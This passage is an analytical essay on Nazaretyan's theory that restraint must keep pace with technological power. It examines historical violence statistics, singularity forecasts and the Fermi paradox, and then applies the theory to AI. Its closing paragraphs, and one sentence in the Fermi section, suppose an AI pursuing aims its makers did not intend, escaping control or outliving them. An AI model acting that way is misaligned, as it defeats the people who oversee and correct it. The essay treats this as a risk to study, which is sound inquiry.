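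His total for all violence is harder to defend. He says that deliberate violence killed up to 4–5 per cent of people in the 20th century, and that war, repression and everyday violence killed roughly similar numbers. If each killed 1.0–1.2 per cent, the total is only 3.0–3.6 per cent. Even that looks too high, because everyday violence could have killed 100–120 million people only if the murder rate had averaged 30–36 per 100,000 a year. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated a world rate of 5.8 for 2021. In the 2014 paper, Nazaretyan instead says that everyday killings always made up the "lion's share".

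Neither paper contains a table of ratios by epoch. The 2014 paper says that war has killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population, with a very slow and unsteady decline. It adds that the full ratio differs by orders of magnitude between the Palaeolithic and post-industrial society, a gap that Nazaretyan thought wide enough to excuse many inaccuracies for now. This contrast is possible only if he meant rich countries in peacetime, not the 20th-century world as a whole. A hundred times his figure for that century would mean that violence killed more than a tenth of the population every year, which no people could survive.

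### Earlier centuries

The 17th century offers some support for a decline. PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, attributes about 8 million deaths to the Thirty Years' War and about 25 million to the war that ended China's Ming dynasty. The world then had about 600 million people. By Nazaretyan's formula, these two wars alone give a ratio of 1.8 per cent (33 million divided by 1.8 billion). But if the true toll in China was 10 million, the ratio is 1.0 per cent and the decline disappears.

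Silaghi-Dumitrescu, in *Arguable Precedence for the World Wars of the Twentieth Century*, finds that wars killed no larger a percentage of the population in the 20th century than in the previous two millennia, which is all the hypothesis strictly requires. A tally on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell is less favourable. It shows no clear trend in the risk of dying in a large war or atrocity from the 13th to the 20th century, but consistently lower tolls before the 13th. Its author doubted that this difference was an artefact of the data. Homicide, however, began to fall around the 15th century, and he suggested that violence had shifted from individuals to regimes. He guessed that violence had declined overall.

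Nazaretyan thought regional comparisons would make the pattern clearer, but his European figures show the opposite trend. He gives Europe about 5.5 million war deaths in the 19th century and more than 70 million in the 20th. If we divide these by Europe's population summed over three dates in each century, roughly 0.9 billion and 1.7 billion, the war ratio rises from about 0.6 to 4 per cent. He attributes the rise to a crisis in which Europeans had run out of places to expand into and turned on one another. Even so, the region that led the world in technology became several times deadlier as its weapons improved.

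### Lions, foragers and early farmers

Because the record is so poor, Nazaretyan relied on indirect comparisons, such as that lions kill one another more often than humans do. The ecologist José María Gómez and his colleagues later searched four million recorded deaths in more than a thousand mammal species for killings within a species (Engelhaupt, 2016). Lions were among the most violent, so Nazaretyan's comparison is correct, but almost any species would seem peaceful compared with them. Gómez's team predicted from our place in the mammalian family tree that other people would cause about 2 per cent of human deaths. Nazaretyan's own figures imply that other people killed at least 3 per cent of those who lived in the 20th century. The share of deaths would be higher, because many of the people he counted were still alive in 2000.

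Lethal violence did not decline steadily in the team's human data either. Co-author Miguel Verdú, quoted by the University of Granada, said it was close to the predicted level in prehistoric societies, increased greatly in chiefdoms and dropped to very low levels in more complex societies. The later drop fits Nazaretyan's view that culture can restrain killing, but the low prehistoric level does not fit his claim that the Palaeolithic was bloodier by orders of magnitude.

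Nazaretyan also cites the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey, who compared wars among Aboriginal people with the Second World War. In Nazaretyan's summary, only the Soviet Union lost a larger share of its population than such tribes usually did. Poland is a clear exception, because it lost about a sixth of its people, compared with about a seventh in the Soviet Union. The comparison also sets a regular toll against a six-year war, so an annual rate is more informative. The anthropologist Lloyd Warner estimated that fighting killed about 200 men in twenty years among some 3,000 people in Arnhem Land, in northern Australia. That is about 330 deaths per 100,000 people a year, roughly ten times the rate of war deaths in the 20th-century world. This rate is strong evidence for Nazaretyan if Arnhem Land was typical, but nobody knows whether it was.

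Nazaretyan's remaining source is Jared Diamond, who wrote that murder is a leading cause of death in bands and tribes. Nazaretyan assumes that these murders include infanticide and the killing of old people. If he counts such deaths in small societies, he has to count them in modern ones too.

Evidence about people who lived without states comes from written observations and skeletons, and both have serious faults. The written observations date mostly from the late 19th century onwards (Our World in Data, *Data review*, 2013), when many such peoples were already trading with states, fighting them or fleeing from them. Skeletons are older, but an arrow through soft tissue may leave no mark on bone, and archaeologists may be more likely to report a massacre than an ordinary cemetery. Thomson and Halstead (2023), in *How violent was the pre-agricultural world?*, call the data "unusually shaky"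 and say they are especially unsure how to estimate death rates from wounds on bones.

In *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, Basava (2025) reviews anthropological literature that includes two well-known sites of early violence. At Jebel Sahaba in the Nile valley, 13,000 to 18,000 years ago, attackers repeatedly wounded or killed men, women and children. Nataruk in Kenya, about 10,000 years old, may preserve the massacre of a group of foragers. It is unclear whether either site is typical. Signs of war are clearer among early farmers, whose numbers were growing, so killing may have increased with farming before it fell.

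### Elias and Pinker

Nazaretyan did not regard his result as unusual. In his 2017 paper, he says that the sociologist Norbert Elias had shown "by figures", during the Second World War, that civilization reduced the percentage of violent deaths. Elias's *The Civilizing Process*, published in 1939, relied mainly on books of manners to trace how self-control grew in Europe as kings took over the use of force. Figures came later, in Manuel Eisner's *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (2003), which found that homicide in Western Europe fell from tens per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages to about one in the mid-20th century. This is the best-documented long decline in violence, though it covers one region and excludes war.

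The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has generally declined. According to a summary in the Breakthrough Institute's *The Long Peace*, 15 per cent of people in "primitive societies" died violently and only 0.03 per cent do now, a 500-fold improvement. But 0.03 per cent of the world's deaths is about 17,000 a year, which could account for battle deaths in a quiet year but not for some 450,000 murders. Including murder raises the modern share to around 1 per cent and reduces the fall to about fifteenfold, which is still very large if the 15 per cent figure is right.

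Pinker's critics dispute that figure too. Basava reports that they object to his grouping together deaths from very different spans of time and space, and that specialists consider his totals for historical wars highly exaggerated. Cold Takes' *Falling everyday violence, bigger wars and atrocities* objects that the book has no single, consistent long-run series of violent deaths. Nazaretyan's ratio would provide one if anyone could calculate it for enough centuries.

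### Larger populations, lower rates

A falling rate of killing may have little to do with restraint. Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt, whose work Basava summarizes, found that war deaths vary with population size regardless of how a society is organised. They concluded that people in small societies are not inherently more violent than people in states. Rahul Oka and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by modelling the sizes of both war parties and populations.

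One argument is that war deaths grow more slowly than population. In a band of 50 people, every adult man may fight and every family may live within reach of the enemy. A country of 50 million sends a small fraction of its people to a distant front. If deaths grew as population to the power 0.75, an exponent invented for illustration, a society 10,000 times larger would have 1,000 times as many deaths. Each member's risk would be a tenth as high, without anyone having become more restrained.

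Even if this objection is right, a person in the larger society is safer. But population and technology have grown together for most of history, so killing per head could have fallen as weapons improved simply because the number of killings was divided by a larger population. To show that restraint made a difference, Nazaretyan would have to compare societies of similar size.

### Rare wars and the latest figures

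Another objection concerns recent history, where the data are better. A few enormous wars account for most war deaths, so the average over any short period depends mainly on whether it includes one of them. Statisticians call such data fat-tailed. In *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb argue that claims of a "long peace" since 1945 are statistically invalid because they ignore these fat tails and because historical death tolls are unreliable.

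If wars on the scale of the Second World War broke out at random once a century on average, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would be about 45 per cent, so the calm since 1945 would be unremarkable. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset reached a similar conclusion from the record of wars between states. In a talk described on a University of Oslo blog, he argued that the record looks essentially stationary. He calculated in 2018 that the postwar calm would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend.

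Other statisticians do see a change. Mathematicians whose research the University of York (2020) announced used an algorithm to look for times since the Napoleonic Wars when the typical size of wars shifted, and found that the world had become more peaceful over the previous 30 years. HumanProgress cites two Norwegian mathematicians who date the turn towards peace to around the Vietnam War. It also reports that the rate of battle deaths fell by about 95 per cent between 1953, when it was 23 per 100,000 people, and 2016. Both sides could be right, because ordinary wars could have become smaller while the risk of a gigantic one stayed the same.

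The years since then have been much worse. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), the most widely used database of armed conflict, recorded about 244,600 deaths from organised violence in 2025. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people that year. There were 65 conflicts involving states, the most since the database's records began in 1946, and eight were between states, also a record. Rustad (2026) notes in *Conflict Trends*, PRIO's annual overview of the same data, that the past five years had more battle deaths than the previous twenty. PRIO's web page gives a total of more than 255,000 deaths for 2025, but the components in Rustad's summary add up to 244,000.

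With a world population of 8.2 billion, Uppsala's total is about 3 deaths per 100,000 people. A century at that rate would produce a ratio of 0.1 per cent, about a tenth of Nazaretyan's figure for 20th-century wars. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because Uppsala counts only people killed directly, while Nazaretyan also included indirect victims. Conflicts involving states accounted for about 153,000 deaths, or 1.9 per 100,000. That is six times the 0.3 that the Breakthrough Institute's summary gave for the early 21st century, but still far below the level of 1953.

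One catastrophe could reverse the trend. On current United Nations projections, the populations of 2000, 2050 and 2100 add up to about 26 billion. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would add nearly 4 percentage points to this century's ratio, more than all the wars of the last century added to that century's ratio.

### What held the killing down?

Nazaretyan attributes the fall in the rate of killing, if it happened, to culture, because something must have offset better weapons and denser populations. He thinks culture redirected people's aggression rather than making them gentler, since crowding tends to make humans and other animals more aggressive. Some biological evidence supports separating aggressiveness from killing. Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026), in *Origins of violence*, compared 100 primate species and found that mild and lethal aggression had evolved largely independently,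 so a species can quarrel constantly and seldom kill.

But causes other than a change in values could also have offset the greater deadliness of weapons. Pinker gives an important role to states, which punish private killing, and to commerce, which makes neighbours more valuable alive than dead. A king who hangs murderers to protect his tax revenue can reduce homicide before anyone's values change. Nuclear deterrence doesn't require a change in values either, since it needs only fear of retaliation.

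Nazaretyan tends to absorb these rival explanations into his own. *Technology, psychology, and crises*, a variant of the 2009 paper, lists economic development among the mechanisms that restrained aggression. He also says that the more destructive a weapon could be, the fewer people it actually kills, and he attributes this to cultural adaptation. If police, markets and fear of retaliation all count as cultural regulation, the hypothesis amounts to little more than the claim that something kept violence in check.

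A narrower version of the hypothesis, in which moral norms made killing rarer, is easier to test. Basava coded how likely 73 societies were to kill different kinds of enemies in war, and compared this with their population, levels of government and centralisation. He found little or no evidence that indiscriminate killing rose or fell with complexity. This fits poorly with Nazaretyan's hypothesis, because he included organisational complexity in his measure of restraint. But the study covers whom societies killed, not how many, so it cannot settle whether the death rate fell.

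Restraint also has a long history. Basava describes how the Mae Enga of Papua New Guinea exempted women, children, the wounded and refugees from attack in their clan wars. In ancient Egypt, an elaborate doctrine of cosmic order justified the slaughter of defeated foreigners. Europeans later developed rules to protect civilians, but generally did not apply them to the people they colonised.

Weapons that governments chose not to use might provide better evidence of restraint. Nazaretyan points to the decades without nuclear war, and finds only one partial precedent, the mutual refusal to use chemical weapons in the Second World War. Yet Japan used gas in China, and Italy had used it in Ethiopia a few years earlier, against opponents that could not reply in kind. That pattern suggests fear of retaliation more than moral progress. Fear of retaliation explains nuclear restraint less easily, because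 the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam, against enemies that had none. Moral revulsion may have contributed, but so may the risk of drawing in the Soviet Union, which had the bomb by 1949.

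## What does it imply for AI and human survival?

Nazaretyan believed that the balance between power and restraint would decide within this century whether humanity survives. *The Polyfurcation Century* (Nazaretyan, 2018) describes the coming decades as a more important turning point than any before, from which history could branch in several directions. Nazaretyan inferred the threat to survival from his law of techno-humanitarian balance and based the timing on a calculation about the pace of evolution.

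### The shrinking intervals

The Australian economist Graeme Snooks made a version of this calculation in 1996, and Panov and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil each made one in 2005. They listed major transitions in the history of life and society, such as the spread of complex cells, farming and industry, and measured the intervals between them, which shrank by a roughly constant factor.

A series like this has an end date even if it contains infinitely many transitions. Suppose the first interval lasts 1,000 years and each later one is half as long as the one before. The total of 1,000 + 500 + 250 and so on never exceeds 2,000 years. More generally, if the first interval is T years and each interval is α times as long as the next, the series ends after

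T × α / (α − 1) years.

That end date is the Singularity, which Nazaretyan puts around the middle of this century. Since nothing can change infinitely fast, he concludes that a four-billion-year-old pattern is about to end, in a transition comparable to the origin of life. Korotayev fitted curves to Panov's list and to one Kurzweil used, and got end dates of 2027 and 2029. He interprets these dates less dramatically, as estimates of when acceleration will give way to a slowdown.

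The result depends on which events go on the list. The intervals between Nazaretyan's own seven turning points do not shrink at a steady rate. Measured between the midpoints of his periods, they are about 1.8 million, 27,000, 5,000, 3,000, 2,300 and 150 years, so each is between 1.3 and 67 times as long as the next. The intervals in Panov's longer list shrink more steadily, but the list includes the beginning of the Middle Ages and the collapse of the Soviet bloc, and another historian might leave out both. People also know recent history in more detail, so almost any list of milestones grows denser towards the time of writing, and its extrapolated end will fall close to the author's lifetime. The agreement between the three calculations is weak evidence if all three relied on similar milestones.

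Nazaretyan thought the regular pattern ruled out external causes of global catastrophes, such as meteorites, and in the 2017 paper he says it "debunks this approach for good and all". But one of his examples is the extinction at the end of the age of dinosaurs, which most geologists attribute to an asteroid. Nothing that animals did could have affected when the asteroid arrived. If the extinction fits the pattern anyway, the fit is partly due to chance or to the choice of events. The evidence for the mid-century deadline is therefore weak, though a society can still have more power than restraint even if there is no deadline.

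### Three outcomes

Nazaretyan describes three "attractors" beyond the Singularity, a term from the study of complex systems for a state towards which a system tends.

One possible outcome is destruction, in which human activity brings down civilization and eventually all life, leaving the Earth like the Moon or Mars. This could take days or millennia. Nazaretyan expects most people would hardly notice the start of the decline, which might look like a return to medieval conditions. Another outcome is stagnation, in which people move the core of their lives into virtual reality. Civilization could stay at that level for a long time, but natural processes would eventually wear it down.

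The remaining outcome is a cosmic phase, in which intelligence begins to influence events far beyond the Earth. This would require radical changes in the mind and what it is made of, possibly including "man-machine structures". Nazaretyan thinks progress has always been an alternative to destruction, never a simple move from worse to better, and he does not present this phase as a utopia.

Nazaretyan had hoped that people would work off their aggression in virtual battles that engaged all the senses. But virtual reality might prevent destruction and still lead to stagnation, and he does not explain how a society would get the benefit without the harm.

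In 2003 the British astronomer Martin Rees put civilization's chance of surviving the century at 50:50, and Nazaretyan agreed at the time. By 2017 he thought this too optimistic, because violence had increased since 2011 and he saw a renewed appetite for small victorious wars. He did not calculate the odds himself, and could not have done so from his equations because he never defined their functions.

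He also did not think humanity could save itself by giving up technology. In his view, people had overcome every past environmental crisis by moving further from nature. He argued that modern medicine allows harmful mutations to accumulate, so that humanity will die out without genetic engineering. He extrapolated that the damage could irreversibly affect human brains around 2050. That was little more than one generation away when he wrote, far too soon for such an effect. His broader position does not depend on this forecast. He took restraint to mean control over how people use technology, and he thought new technology might be part of the solution.

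### The silent universe

Around 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why, if intelligent life is common, we see no sign of it. This question, known as the Fermi paradox, was especially hard for Nazaretyan because he thought meteorites had carried life to every suitable planet in the galaxy. He also thought physics set no absolute limit on what intelligence could control, so any old civilization should be easy to notice.

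Nazaretyan argues that power can grow without limit but self-control may not. In his view, most civilizations destroy themselves before they reach the cosmic phase, and perhaps only one survives. He calls this a natural selection of planetary civilizations. In a darker version, none survives, because every mind needs enemies. He suspects that even a "post-human" mind that joined people with machines might need an enemy to hold its group together.

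This failure can explain the silence only if it is almost universal. If 1,000 civilizations arose and each had a 1 per cent chance of surviving, the chance that all of them failed would be about 1 in 23,000. Nazaretyan attributes the craving for hatred and fear partly to the limbic system, a set of structures in the human brain, but there is no reason to expect life on other planets to have the same structures.

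He also assumes that every possible event happens, and infers that evolution has begun in many places. But in a limited region of space, a possible event may happen once or never. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord (2018) found that present uncertainty about the origins of life and intelligence leaves a substantial chance that we are alone in the observable universe. If we are, self-destruction cannot explain why we see no other civilizations, because there were none to destroy themselves. Destruction by AI is an especially poor explanation, since an AI that outlived its makers could itself spread through space.

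### A common cause instead of a common enemy

Nazaretyan held that groups such as tribes, states, religions and classes have always kept the peace among their members by directing aggression at outsiders, and that the struggle against an enemy also gave people's lives meaning. He considered this habit suicidal with modern weapons. His remedy was to build solidarity on a common cause, such as repairing damage that people had caused through thoughtlessness.

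Nazaretyan cites social-psychological experiments as evidence that this is possible. In the best-known experiment of this kind, in 1954, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues divided 22 boys at an Oklahoma summer camp into two groups. Competition for prizes led to raids and fights. Hostility faded after the boys had to work together on problems such as a failure of the camp's water supply. But the adults in charge had arranged those problems, and no one has that kind of authority over governments.

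Nazaretyan's historical example is the compromises that the nuclear powers reached in the 1960s, including the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. He saw these as the first coalitions in history against a faceless threat. But the example supports a more modest remedy than his, in which states cooperate against a shared danger without giving up their rivalries. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the test ban while each still regarded the other as its main enemy.

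Nazaretyan proposed an international network of clubs and public universities that would teach Big History and show that no nation has a separate future. He thought it could be fully operating about a year and a half after organising began. In the long run, he wanted national, religious and class distinctions to fade while differences between individuals and small groups increased. This goal seems to conflict with his rule of redundant variety, under which diverse societies have a better chance in a crisis than uniform ones. He also admitted that most people had never been ready for solidarity without an enemy, and that long periods of peace left them nostalgic for "new demons".

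### Who has applied the idea to AI?

In 2014 Nazaretyan reviewed *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of essays on superintelligent machines, for the journal *Minds and Machines*. Yet his papers of 2017 and 2018 do not treat AI as a separate danger. They mention human-machine minds only as possible heirs to humanity that would face the same problem of self-control. He also quotes the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned about intelligent robots, among other things, in his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). But the worry he takes from Joy is that cheap, destructive knowledge will reach irresponsible people.

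Few writers seem to have applied the hypothesis directly to AI. In *The role of contemporary technoscience in overcoming of the global techno-humanitarian disbalance*, Shcherbin (2023) uses Nazaretyan's concepts but discusses technology in general. He attributes the imbalance to the different speeds of biological, social and technological evolution, and wants natural scientists, engineers and scholars of society to work together to correct it. However, better knowledge of people does not necessarily lead to restraint, since advertisers and secret police can use it too.

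In 2020, two scholars at the National Transport University in Kyiv compared Nazaretyan's approach with that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. As they see it, Bostrom and other transhumanists, who want to enhance human beings, regard technology as part of human nature, while Nazaretyan sees it as a foreign environment that people survive by creating restraints. The scholars built a model on each view and preferred Bostrom's. The contrast is overdrawn. Nazaretyan thought that early hominids could not have survived without tools, and in his best outcome people may merge with machines. Bostrom has written at length about how technology could destroy us.

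Other Russian-language work reaches similar conclusions without drawing on Nazaretyan. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Cultural Problem* (2020), Akhromeeva, Malinetsky and Posashkov define culture as a system of limits that people accept for themselves, and argue that the response to AI has to come mainly from culture. One of their chief worries is that if AI systems control nuclear forces, leaders may have no time to talk to each other before a mistake becomes a war. They cite the bans on chemical and biological weapons as precedents for restraint.

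Malinetsky, Akhromeeva and Toropygina (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Revolution in Culture*, add that AI could make people childish and easy to control. In Nazaretyan's terms, technological potential would rise while cultural regulation fell. Much of their evidence is anecdotal. For example, they report that none of the roughly 250 physics students at a lecture had heard of the poet Omar Khayyam. Their claim that computers finished chess as a human culture looks wrong, since the website Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022, 25 years after a computer beat the world champion.

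Game theory poses a more serious challenge to Nazaretyan. Stavrovsky (2021), in *Wiener Equilibrium and Technological Progress*, imagines two inventors who separately discover how to build a military AI that guarantees victory. Both see that it might endanger even its owner. They can agree to stop, but neither can trust the other to comply, so both continue. Stavrovsky concludes that we should expect people to build any valuable technology they know how to build, and should prepare for the consequences instead of trying to prevent it. He uses AI only as an illustration and does not discuss Nazaretyan. But if he is right, restrained societies may lose an arms race before unrestrained ones destroy themselves as Nazaretyan expected.

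Stavrovsky's conclusion holds only if each side does better by continuing to develop AI no matter what the other does. If the AI would probably destroy its builder as well, each side would prefer to stop as long as the other did, and reliable inspections could keep an agreement in place. His example of gene editing is also less discouraging than he suggests. He describes China as having almost no restrictions on experiments on people, but in 2019 a Chinese court jailed the scientist He Jiankui for creating gene-edited babies.

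### When one person can destroy everyone

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from common materials. A few people would have used it regardless of the consequences for themselves, and moral progress among everyone else would not have stopped them.

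Some invented numbers show how hard this problem is. Suppose a million people could each destroy civilization, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. The chance that civilization survives ten years is about 1 in 22,000. If moral education halves everyone's willingness to destroy it, the chance rises to only 0.7 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance, that willingness would have to fall about 95-fold.

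Nazaretyan saw this danger when he warned that advanced weapons were slipping out of governments' control. But his educational programme would mainly change the majority, and this threat comes from the few it fails to change. Bostrom argues that a world with such a technology would need extremely effective policing and global governance, though he recognises that both could be abused. Nazaretyan could count both as cultural regulation, since his concept includes laws and institutions. His law would then still hold, but moral restraint alone would not provide all the regulation it requires.

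### Does the pattern carry over to AI?

If the techno-humanitarian filter worked in the past, it worked on many separate societies. When one destroyed itself, others remained and could learn from it, but a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to learn. Nazaretyan extends the selection to planets, but this does not improve the Earth's chances. The hypothesis applies better to AI if smaller accidents come first, because people could then acquire what he called an adequate sense of menace, though this is not guaranteed.

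Past survival may also be a poor guide to future survival. Historians can count societies that collapsed, because they left ruins and neighbours, but nobody can observe a past in which humanity died out. If our ancestors had faced seven crises with an even chance of surviving each, their chance of surviving all seven would have been 1 in 128, but anyone able to look back would still see seven successes. Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), argues that this effect does not bias estimates of risk the way survivorship bias does. In any case, most of Nazaretyan's crises threatened particular societies or regions, so surviving them is little evidence that humanity would survive a danger to everyone at once.

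Panov, who works within the theory, says it is unknown whether the theory extends to the distant future beyond the Singularity, because the pace of evolution should change significantly and its laws may change too. He still expects the theory to help explain such changes.

Another difference is that AI may leave less time for restraint to develop than iron or nuclear weapons did. By Nazaretyan's dating, about six centuries passed between the spread of iron weapons and the ethical teaching that he thought restrained them. The nuclear test ban came 18 years after Hiroshima. Nazaretyan did not apply his idea to AI himself, but an example with invented numbers shows how it might apply. Suppose the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every six months. If developers need three months to put a new safeguard in place, task length grows by about 41 per cent in that time. Task length measures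 skill, not destructive power, so it is only a rough substitute for technological potential. A developer could gain time by delaying its next model before any accident had happened, but that would depart from Nazaretyan's pattern, in which restraint follows disaster.

The largest difference is that an AI system may act by itself. Slyusarev and Khusyainov (2019), in *Человек и «умная» техника* ("Humans and 'Smart' Technology"), describe technology as humanity's "obedient creation". Nazaretyan's theory makes much the same assumption, since axes and warheads do nothing until people use them. If an AI pursues aims that its makers did not intend, even a society of perfectly restrained users could lose control of it, so developers would have to build restraint into the AI as well. Such restraint would resemble the inborn inhibition of Lorenz's lions more than the cultural restraint that Nazaretyan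 thought had replaced instinct. Inborn inhibition is unreliable even in lions, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an AI's restraint will hold.
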